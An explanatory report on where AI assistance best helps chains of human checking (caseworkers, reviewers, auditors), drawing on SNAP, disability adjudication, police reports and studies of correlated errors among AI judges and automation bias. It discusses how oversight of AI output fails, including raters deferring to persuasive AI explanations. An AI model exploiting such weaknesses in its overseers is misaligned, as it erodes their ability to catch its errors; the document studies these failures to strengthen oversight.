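# Where to put AI assistance in a chain of human oversight: worker, reviewer or auditor

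## Who checks whom, and where AI can help

Hospitals, software companies, armies and welfare offices depend on people checking other people's work. One person, or lately an AI system, produces a diagnosis, a decision or a piece of code, and someone else checks it before it takes effect. If the two disagree, a third person may settle the matter, and months later an auditor may review the case as part of a sample. AI tools can help at any of these points. An organisation that can afford only one tool has to decide who gets it, based on where it would catch the most errors and when it would do more good with the person checking the work than with the person doing it.

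### One claim, four roles

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, has an unusually complete chain of checks. Suppose a warehouse employee with irregular shifts applies. A state caseworker interviews her, reads her pay stubs and lease, enters the figures in the eligibility system and calculates her monthly benefit. The caseworker is the *worker*, the person or AI system that produces the work to be checked. The worker acts first, talks to the applicant as well as reading her documents, and can still change anything, if necessary after asking her another question.

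In some states, an experienced colleague then examines the case before any money goes out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) calls this step preauthorization review. The colleague is the *reviewer*, someone who checks work before it takes effect. Reviewers work quickly and mainly from the file. In one state, experienced staff spent under five minutes a case when they checked only income. A reviewer who finds a mistake sends the case back to the caseworker before the household is paid the wrong amount. Other states have supervisors look at cases before certification, or require a second person to review cases processed by new staff, according to the US Department of Agriculture's summary *SNAP Payment Accuracy* (2025).

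Each month the state also draws a random sample of households already on the program. Its *auditors* (people who check a sample of finished work, or check the reviewers themselves) go back through the files, interview the household again and gather new information. The advocacy group FRAC (2026) points out that they spend far more time on a case than frontline staff do, and often use data that frontline staff lack. Auditors therefore have the most information about a case, but only after the decision has been made. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, states must still recover overpayments and make up underpayments, so errors in an audited household's benefits are corrected. Households outside the sample are helped only indirectly, when auditors find a pattern and the state changes its training or its forms. Federal staff then check the auditors' work by reviewing about half of the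 50,000 cases that states examine each year.

When the federal finding contradicts the state's, the case calls for an *arbiter*, the person or panel that rules when earlier judgments disagree or need confirming. Under the governing regulation, eCFR's *Federal monitoring*, a state has 20 calendar days to request one. The arbiter must have had no direct part in the federal check, reviews only the disputed points and any arithmetic mistakes found along the way, and has 20 days to rule.

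Some arbiters come in earlier and see more. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the Social Security disability program, where a claimant who disputes a state examiner's decision can ask for reconsideration and then for a hearing before a judge. The judge considers the claim afresh and may take new evidence. An Appeals Council sits above the judge. This report uses "overseer" to mean any reviewer, arbiter, supervisor or auditor, as opposed to the worker.

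Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw a similar map for work in which an AI system takes part. Their "task layer" contains the work, the system and its users, and an "oversight layer" monitors all of that and can intervene. They divide oversight further by what it acts on:

- Real-time oversight stops or changes a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient.
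- Systemic oversight changes the system or the way people use it. A developer who notices a model's performance drifting across many cases, and retrains it, is doing this.
- Compliance oversight enforces law and contract. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order a retraining.

SNAP reviewers check work in real time. SNAP auditors check a sample, which exposes recurring mistakes and is also used to set penalties. Newsweek reporter Blake notes in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that from October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves, and that the national rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62%.

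Gaube and colleagues treat these as roles, and one person can hold several, which complicates talk of "helping the worker". Software that highlights suspect regions of a scan helps a radiologist as a worker. If the software writes the report and the radiologist is asked to sign it, the radiologist becomes the reviewer of a machine's work.

They also set out what an overseer needs to be effective. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to step in, and an intervention has to still be feasible. AI mostly helps with noticing and interpreting. It cannot supply a pay stub that nobody handed in or let an auditor stop a payment that went out in March.

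### How good is a check?

A check's *detection rate* is the share of the errors reaching it that it catches. If a reviewer receives ten files with a wrong income figure and corrects five, the detection rate is 50%. In a simulation, Chohlas-Wood assumes the same rate for a reviewer who searches one part of a file without AI help. An *escaped error* is one that gets past every check.

A *false alarm* is sound work that a check marks as wrong. Chohlas-Wood assumes that one AI flag in five is false, and that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, whether it is real or false. But what counts as sound depends on the rules. In an example from FRAC, auditors must record a correctly calculated benefit as an error because the landlord's form lacks a phone number.

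Overseers who catch more errors also tend to raise more false alarms. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers clues until there is enough evidence to act. An overseer who acts on less evidence will catch more errors but also interfere with more sound work. A study reporting only that reviewers with AI raised more problems therefore doesn't show how many of those were false alarms.

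*Coverage* is the share of cases that a check includes. In fiscal 2014 and 2015, the Social Security Administration checked a random 1.6% of its judges' favorable disability decisions before paying out, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). The reviewers, however skilled, never saw about 98% of the errors in favorable decisions.

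*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that should overrule it. For example, a tool might misread a pay stub and mark the case as clean, and the reviewer might approve it even though the stub on the screen shows a different figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this kind of error, overlooking a problem the system failed to flag, from acting on wrong advice. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Both conditions seem likely in a busy office that has just bought a tool.

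### Assisting, replacing and selecting

"Using AI for review" can mean that AI helps the reviewer, does the reviewing, or decides which cases the reviewer gets. People often confuse these uses, even though they affect errors differently.

The Social Security Administration uses its Insight software only to assist staff. The software compares the text of a disability decision with the agency's records and alerts staff to roughly 30 kinds of quality problem. Glaze and colleagues stress that Insight makes no decisions, and that its interface gives staff a reminder to treat an alert as a starting point for their own analysis. The agency has also used AI solely to select cases. A statistical model estimated which pending claims would probably succeed, and staff generally took those claims first. The agency hid the estimates from adjudicators to avoid swaying them.

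Replacement is usually combined with selection. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team had people and an AI system judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The team distinguishes "rater assistance", in which a person judges with an AI helper, from "hybridization", in which each judges alone and a rule decides whose verdict counts. Their rule used the AI's verdict wherever its confidence exceeded 0.62, which replaced the human judge on 1,638 sentences and sent the other 280 to people. Over the whole set, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and a majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%. On the 280 hard sentences sent to people, however, the human raters were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Whether a person adds anything at a given level can therefore depend on which cases the selection step sends there.

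In food benefits, one product can do two of these jobs. A risk score selects cases likely to contain an error but doesn't show where the error is. An AI flag that points to a mismatch between a pay stub and the wage the caseworker typed in assists the reviewer. But if reviewers open only the flagged cases, the flags also select cases, and the rest go through unread. In spring 2026, 16 of the 39 states that answered a survey for *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*, from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, already had tools that flag high-risk cases for extra review. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses cases and flags possible problems, Blake reports. If errors fall in those states, it will take some care to work out whether reviewers got better at finding errors or were given cases more likely to contain them.

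### Why AI safety research starts with the judge

In AI safety, *scalable oversight* refers to methods that use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge well alone. The term's meaning has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of training AI systems well with limited human oversight. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Having too much work to check is a different problem from having work that is too hard to check, and Jain and colleagues prefer the name "amplified oversight" partly because "scalable" suggests the first.

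This research gives AI help to the human judge almost by default. Common training methods rely on people to rate a model's answers. If raters cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, training rewards answers for looking good. As models improve, their answers become harder to rate, so researchers try to help raters judge better, for example with a *critique*, an AI-written list of possible flaws in the work.

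A welfare agency can give an AI tool to the caseworker or to the reviewer. When the worker is itself an AI, equipping the worker means using a better model or having the model check its own answer. Either may well reduce errors, but neither gives the person in charge independent grounds for trusting the result, because both rely on the system under suspicion.

Help for the judge can also fail. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation may defer every time, in which case the human adds nothing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help judges who can already see the output of a system that is usually right. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, and *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

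### The case for the worker and the case for the overseer

Every case passes through the worker's hands, so helping the worker can prevent errors in any case before someone receives a wrong payment or a wrong diagnosis, and nobody has to catch them later. U.S. Digital Response's *How states can improve SNAP payment accuracy*, which draws on the nonprofit's work with three states, attributes errors more to complicated rules and clumsy software than to ignorance, and recommends systems that make mistakes difficult. One of the group's designs puts the pay stub next to the box where the caseworker types the income. The worker can also reach errors that don't show up in the file. States in the APHSA survey traced payment errors about equally to households and to agencies, and if an applicant never mentions a job, a reviewer or an AI reading the documents has nothing to find. A caseworker with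 a better interview question might bring it out. Late help also takes more work to use. One Insight user told the inspector general that most of the feedback arrived after the decision was written, so using it meant rewriting the decision.

The argument for giving AI to the overseer rests on independence. A tool that helps the worker also puts its own mistakes into the work, and somebody has to be in a position to notice them. In American food benefit policy, this independence has a drawback. Federal guidance discourages overlap between quality control staff and eligibility workers, according to U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates*, and states complain in the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* that such barriers keep them from reacting to the causes of errors in time. But there was reason for distrust, because states stood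 to lose money by reporting their true error rates and to earn bonuses by reporting low ones. An older federal audit, *FNS Quality Control Process*, found that states used consultants and review committees to mitigate the errors their own auditors had identified, rather than to improve decisions, and concluded that the official error rate was too low. Independence can also be lost by accident when a worker and a reviewer rely on the same AI tool. They will probably miss some of the same things, and these *correlated misses* make the second check less useful than its detection rate suggests.

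The Social Security Administration came close to comparing the two positions, because it gave its Insight software both to the staff who draft judges' decisions and to the analysts who review those decisions on appeal. Analysts who used the tool recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't, and adjudicators sent back 12.6% of the users' cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5% of the non-users' cases. But the analysts chose whether to use it, so the users may have been more careful to begin with, and a recorded error could be a false alarm. For the drafters, the agency counted how often they ran the software and what it flagged. It did not measure whether their decisions improved or whether fewer came back from appeal, and the inspector general could not tell whether the tool had helped them.

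## How errors get through several checks

An agency's records may not show which position gains more from a tool, as with Insight. An organisation can still settle part of the question with a small arithmetic model of a chain of checks, and use it to see which quantities it needs to know and how much each could change the result.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a worker handles every case, a reviewer looks at every case before it takes effect, and an auditor opens a random sample afterwards. The worker gets some share of the cases wrong. The reviewer catches some of those errors, and the share that gets past her is one minus her detection rate. The auditor can only catch an error in a file he opens, so the share he removes is his coverage times his detection rate. Multiplying these together gives the number of escaped errors:

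escaped errors = cases × error rate × (1 − reviewer detection) × (1 − audit coverage × audit detection)

If a worker handles 1,000 cases with an error rate of 10%, the worker makes 100 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them lets 40 through. An auditor who samples 5% of cases and catches 90% of the errors in them removes 1.8 of the 40 on average, which leaves 38.2. The table shows the effect of improving one thing at a time.

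| Change | Errors that take effect | Errors left after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 38.2 |
| Worker makes 30% fewer errors | 28 | 26.7 |
| Reviewer catches 75% instead of 60% | 25 | 23.9 |
| Auditor samples 50% of cases instead of 5% | 40 | 22.0 |
| Auditor catches 99% instead of 90% | 40 | 38.0 |

Because the formula is a product, halving any one of its four factors halves the escapes. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors has to reach 80% to halve their miss rate, while one who catches 90% only has to reach 95%.

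The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't show which level should get AI assistance. That depends on which factor AI can reduce most, and at what cost. Raising reviewer detection from 60% to 75% cuts the miss rate by 37.5%. A worker's tool that prevented 40% of errors instead of 30% would do better, leaving 22.9 errors.

The audit factor differs because coverage limits it. At 5% coverage, even a perfect auditor would leave 38 of the 40 errors in place. An AI tool that makes auditors more accurate on the same small sample would therefore barely reduce the number of remaining errors, whereas one that lets them open many more files could reduce it a lot. But opening more files takes a lot of time if people have to read them. Going from 50 audits to 500 catches about 16 more errors, or one for every 28 extra files. An auditor who can pick out the risky files would catch more errors per file.

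The middle column of the table also matters, because an audit may catch an error only after the harm, when the agency has already paid the wrong benefit or the surgeon has already operated. Raising audit coverage to 50% gives the lowest final count in the table, but all 40 errors still take effect first. The organisation should compare the last column if an error can easily be put right later, and the middle column if it can't. Audits improve the middle column only through what workers and reviewers learn from them for next time.

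### When two checks miss the same errors

Multiplying the factors is valid only if an error that got past the reviewer is no harder than any other for the auditor to find. That is rarely true, because some errors are harder than others for everyone to find. Almost anyone can spot a wage typed with an extra zero, but nobody working from the file can find out about a job that the applicant never mentioned.

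Suppose an AI tool can spot 40 of the worker's 100 errors, always the same 40, and the reviewer alone catches 60% of any others. If only the worker uses the tool, he corrects those 40 and passes on 60. The reviewer catches 36 of them, so 24 remain before the audit. If only the reviewer uses it, she receives all 100 errors, corrects the 40 that the tool flags and finds 36 of the rest herself, so 24 still remain. If both use it, the worker corrects the 40, the reviewer's copy has nothing left to flag, and 24 remain.

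Detection rates can't simply be multiplied when the worker and the reviewer use the same tool. On work that nobody has run through the tool, the reviewer and the tool together catch 76% of errors. If that rate held for the 60 errors that an assisted worker leaves, only 14.4 would get through. But the worker has already removed everything the tool can detect, so the assisted reviewer catches only 60% of the 60 that remain, and 24 get through. A vendor's trial on unassisted work would thus overstate how much the tool helps a reviewer whose workers already use it. To get down to 14.4, the reviewer would need a second tool that caught 40% of the errors the first had missed.

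Engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the versions cannot be assumed to fail independently, and that it is hard to assess how dependent their failures are.

For two checkers, the general rule is short. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give it for two AI models that both accept the same false claim. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then:

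chance that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

When the checkers' misses are unrelated, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. In their example, one checker misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%. Together they miss 0.5% if their misses are unrelated, but 5% if the first checker also misses every error the second one misses. The combined miss rate is ten times higher in the second case, even though each checker's own accuracy is the same in both.

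The same thing can happen to the auditor in the worked example. He misses 10 errors in 100 overall, but all 10 could be among the 40 that the reviewer let through, so he would catch only 30 of those 40, or 75%. This hardly matters at 5% coverage, but at 50% coverage the number of errors that escape rises from 22 to 25.

A person and a machine can share misses even when neither influences the other, simply because some cases are hard for both. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied this for software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. They worked through an example with invented but realistic figures, looking only at patients who have cancer. Nine in ten of these cases are easy and one in ten is difficult:

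| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Software fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses the cancer when the software marks it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses the cancer when the software doesn't mark it | 18% | 90% |

The reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. If the developers cut the software's misses on easy cases to a tenth, the reader's overall miss rate falls only to 18.7%, even though the great majority of cases are easy, because the marks make little difference to what the reader decides on those cases. The same tenfold improvement on the rare difficult cases lowers the rate to 17.1%. With these figures, the reader would still miss 16.6% of cancers if the software marked every one, since readers also dismiss areas that the software has correctly marked. These calculations assume that readers stay just as attentive when the software improves.

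An organisation choosing a tool for a reviewer should therefore ask how well it detects the errors that the reviewer misses now. A tool with a modest overall detection rate could be the better choice if it detects those errors well.

### How much AI checkers overlap

The example with 24 remaining errors assumed that two copies of a tool always spot the same errors. That is close to what Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found. They had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks, one of which was judging whether a program was correct, and collected 174,384 votes. When one model voted several times, with some randomness in its answers, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00. For freely downloadable models from different families the average was about 0.6. (These figures estimate an underlying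 tendency to err together, and run higher than the ρ in the formula above.)

A second look by the same model can still help when the first attempt contains slips. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then had each model review the resulting programs without running them. GPT-5.5's own programs passed the tests on 71.6% of problems, and on 84.5% after it had reviewed them itself. Claude's stayed at 91.4%, because its self-review repaired three programs and broke three others. This may be because GPT-5.5 left more slips that it could catch on review, while most of Claude's remaining failures were on problems beyond its ability.

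Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula, *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), converts *k* judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, who were themselves split on many items, so some of the 51 may be matters of opinion. The 2.18 figure is more robust, since Kohli got values between 2.0 and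 2.5 on other tasks too.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the same formula to separate two kinds of error. Averaging several judges' scores mostly cancels chance errors, such as those of a tired reviewer, but not errors that the judges share. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. The panel's average is therefore much steadier than one judge's score, and so looks more trustworthy, but it is nearly as biased.

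Buying the worker's and the reviewer's AI tools from different developers may do little to stop both tools from missing the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested the idea on 15 models, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Because a different developer is weak evidence that the second tool is accurate or makes different errors, it is better to choose that tool for its accuracy and for how rarely it repeats the first tool's errors when both are tested on the organisation's own cases.

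Human reviewers seem to differ from each other more than AI reviewers do. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing the human reviewers had raised. So the first AI reviewer added to a human panel probably contributes more new points than the second or third. The study can't show how many flaws all the reviewers missed, because it counted the problems they raised and nobody had a full list of each paper's flaws.

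### What an extra approval costs

The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper. The escape formula omits false alarms, so an organisation that measured only escapes would never have a reason to stop adding checks.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), treat an organisation as an arrangement of fallible people who approve or reject projects. A project needs approval at every level in what they call a hierarchy, but only one approval in a polyarchy. According to *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), their 1986 paper began this line of work, and the 1988 paper extends it to groups of any size that require any number of approvals.

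An example with two reviewers shows the trade-off. Suppose each approves 40% of the bad cases and rejects 5% of the sound ones, and the organisation has 100 bad cases and 900 sound ones. If their mistakes are independent, both reviewers approve a bad case with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and a sound case with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers' mistakes.

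| Rule | Bad cases approved | Sound cases rejected | Bad approved, correlated | Sound rejected, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| Two, both must approve | 16 | 88 | 28 | 66 |
| Two, either can approve | 64 | 2 | 52 | 24 |

Compared with a single reviewer, serial approval admits fewer bad cases but rejects more good ones. A polyarchy, in which any one reviewer's approval is enough, has the opposite effect. Both effects shrink as the reviewers' mistakes become more correlated, and with perfectly correlated mistakes a second reviewer would change nothing.

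In American benefits administration, preauthorization review of food benefits works like a hierarchy, while disability appeals work more like a polyarchy because one favourable decision can be enough. Appeals correct wrongful refusals, but they also give each unsound claim another chance of approval. An AI tool that makes an overseer stricter would have quite different effects in the two systems.

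Which arrangement is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Li and Hai prove that as wrong approvals become more harmful relative to wrong rejections, the best number of required approvals never falls. They also chose voting rules for panels of AI models using half of their items and tested the rules on the other half. A simple majority had a loss of 60.25. Setting the number of required approvals according to the relative harm of the two mistakes reduced the loss to 52.50, even with errors treated as independent. Also accounting for correlation between errors reduced it to 50.77, so most of the gain came from weighing the two mistakes.

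A reviewer who corrects work, instead of just approving or rejecting it, can also introduce errors. The reviewer in the first example fixes 60 of the worker's 100 errors, but she would cancel out that benefit if she spoiled 60 of the 900 sound cases, or 6.7%. If better tools reduced the worker's errors to 10, she would fix six at the same detection rate, and spoiling 0.6% of the sound cases would cancel out the benefit.

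Xiang and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13, and the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. When it reviewed its own weaker programs, it repaired 21 and broke six. The comparison is small, and the reviewers could not test their changes, but in general, as the worker improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more sound work to damage. An organisation that has given its workers better tools should check whether its existing form of review is still worthwhile, and may do better with a reviewer who sends queries back than with one who rewrites the work.

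### When the reviewer runs out of time

False alarms also use up the reviewer's time. Suppose she has 5,000 minutes for the 1,000 cases, the tool again spots 40 of the 100 errors, and each flag takes her an extra five minutes, as Chohlas-Wood assumed for food benefits. If one flag in five is false, the tool raises 50 flags, which take 250 minutes. She then has time to read only 950 cases in full, and about 26 errors get through instead of 24. With 160 false flags instead of ten, she reads 800 cases in full and about 31 errors get through. At about 400 false flags, or ten for every real one, she would do just as well without the tool.

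When the worker has the tool, the worker spends time on the false flags, the reviewer keeps all of her time, and the count stays at 24. If reviewers are the bottleneck, as they often are, that is a reason to give the tool to the worker, even though both positions catch the same errors in theory. This holds only if the worker has the time and motive to deal with the flags properly.

AI help for workers can also increase the number of cases, the first factor in the formula. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. If the agency used to approve 40 harmful applications in 1,000, it now approves 20 in every 1,000 but receives 3,000, so 60 get through.

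Even that assumes the reviewers can keep up. Naito notes that the number of submissions times the time each one needs cannot exceed the reviewers' total time. If there are too many submissions, reviewers must leave some unread or skim them all. Suppose again that one submission in ten contains an error, and that AI has raised the reviewers' detection rate from 60% to 80%. Of 3,000 submissions, 300 contain errors. Reviewers who read all of them would miss 60. If they only have time for 1,000, they catch 80 errors and 220 get through. If the tool also doubles their speed, they read 2,000 and 140 errors get through, which is still more than three times the original 40.

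Some evidence supports both halves of this problem. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. The constraint is a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated for a real agency.

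Reviewer overload is worst where anyone can submit, as with patents, lawsuits and scientific papers. A hospital with a fixed staff has more control over its caseload, so better tools may let its reviewers keep up. Where submissions keep growing, one-off improvements only delay the overload. If the reviewing load grows by 30% a year and the reviewers' capacity is otherwise flat, a tool that doubles that capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years.

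## How checking changes when AI does the work

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer catches the same share of errors whoever did the work. Suppose an AI tool cuts the workers' errors from 100 in 1,000 cases to 70. If the reviewer still catches 60% of them, 28 errors get past her, compared with 40 before. But if she becomes less careful as a result and catches only 45%, 38.5 get past her and almost all of the benefit disappears. At about 43%, no benefit is left.

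When AI does the work, a reviewer could catch a smaller share of errors because errors have become rare, the work looks polished, or she trusts its source. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and some experiments with programmers suggest the opposite.

### When errors are rare

The classic evidence on rarity comes from visual search experiments. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rarer the *prevalence effect*. After many pictures without a target, people tend to stop looking sooner.

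The effect could matter a lot for a reviewer whose AI system makes one mistake in 200 cases. It is less likely to cause trouble in the example above, where errors fall from 10% of cases to 7%, a far smaller change than in the experiment. Checking a benefit calculation also differs from scanning a picture, because the reviewer can work through a fixed list of figures and knows when she has finished.

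### When the draft reads well

AI also changes what the work looks like. In Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast episode about police reports, the data scientist Anthony Berghammer says officers can be tempted to skim an AI draft because it reads better than anything they could have written. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, expects officers to check closely while a tool is new and then grow complacent. These are opinions, but another guest, the criminologist Ian Adams, has tested how supervisors respond to AI-drafted reports.

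Adams et al. asked 92 supervisors to assess 80 police reports from a field trial. The supervisors had spent an average of almost 22 years approving such reports. According to the ACLU, the American civil liberties group, officers had drafted 20 of the 80 with Draft One, which turns body-camera transcripts into reports. The supervisors didn't know which ones, and they guessed no better than chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete and less accurate. The difference in accuracy was enough to move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Yet they approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

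Despite the prose, these supervisors had some doubts about the AI-assisted reports, but their doubts made no visible difference to what they approved. They declined to approve nearly four in five reports of each kind, so they were not simply approving everything. With only 20 AI-assisted reports, the study could have missed a modest difference in approvals. It also measured the supervisors' impressions of accuracy, which may not match the number of factual errors they would have caught.

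Draft One works only from the transcript, so it leaves out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned aloud. Sergeants who read that a driver answered three questions cannot tell, however carefully they read, that the driver's hands were shaking. The officer does know, but is now the first reviewer of an AI draft instead of the writer of the report, and may be a worse witness as a result. Adams argues on Just Science that people remember less of a report they reviewed than of one they wrote, and suggests that officers record their own account first, let the AI tidy it and then edit every sentence.

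Officers' impressions of such a tool also do not reliably show its effects. In an earlier randomised trial, Adams's team found that Draft One saved no time, yet about half of the officers who had used it believed it had.

### When the reviewer defers

A reviewer can also see an error and leave it uncorrected. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by making the error very easy to see. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the grade came from either a colleague or an algorithm, then asked them to enter the grade they thought fair.

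When the original grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.39 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.59 points away if they thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the algorithm label left final grades 0.30 points further from the fair grade than the human label did. That means the remaining error was 22% larger, not that 22% fewer teachers corrected the grade. When the original grade was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

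Megalokonomou argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness from an AI as a sign of competence. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the teachers answered questions about the grader only after they had graded, and on average they rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague, even when its grade was harsh. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. But some of these differences were too uncertain to rely on, so a school shouldn't choose its reviewers by age.

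Because the list revealed the answer, the experiment mainly measured whether teachers were willing to overrule a grade. A tool that points out errors would do little to help a reviewer who sees an error but lets it stand. She might need clearer authority to overrule the system, or a rule that she enters her own grade before seeing the machine's.

In another experiment, managers had to find the errors themselves. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and analysed how 813 of them did on a checking task about a week later. The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Depending on their group, they were told that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an "AI employee" named ALEX-3, or a human employee named Alex. Overall, the labels had no significant effect on how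 well the managers checked. Those in the AI tool group caught 41% of the errors, so the 60% in the worked example may be too high for a reviewer in a hurry.

The labels did matter for managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those surveyed. In this group, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of an AI tool lowered managers' error-catching score by 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. The score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of their flags that were correct. The share of errors caught fell from 37% to 30%. At those rates, an AI labelled an employee would have to make about 10% fewer errors than one labelled a tool for managers to miss the same number.

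The same managers also asked for another reviewer more often when the drafts came from an AI employee (about 72%) than when they came from an AI tool (50%). They also assigned themselves about nine percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents in the AI employee case. Wiles and colleagues are concerned that managers might use extra review as a substitute for checking. But many of the requests were sensible. A request earned a reward if the manager had caught fewer than half of the errors and a penalty otherwise, and the AI employee label made these managers more likely to choose correctly. Whether more errors would escape in the end depends on the second reviewer, who now has more work.

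This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the 16% figure. If the subgroup made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, only about 60 of its members saw each label. Organisations that put AI on their organisation charts may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, although firm size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern.

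### Why programmers may look harder

Experiments on code have found no such relaxation. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and varied which ones they labelled. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points suggests that they scanned it about as closely with or without the label.

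The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into comparing the code with the prompt. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found. They cite earlier research in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra attention may well have been useful.

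*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) measured preference instead of attention. The researchers had 111 students and 14 professionals choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. AI models had written both fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one and let them switch. Most ignored the information, but some switched away from the fix they now believed was AI-written. Switching because of a label isn't careful checking either, since a participant who distrusts AI could drop a better fix for a worse one.

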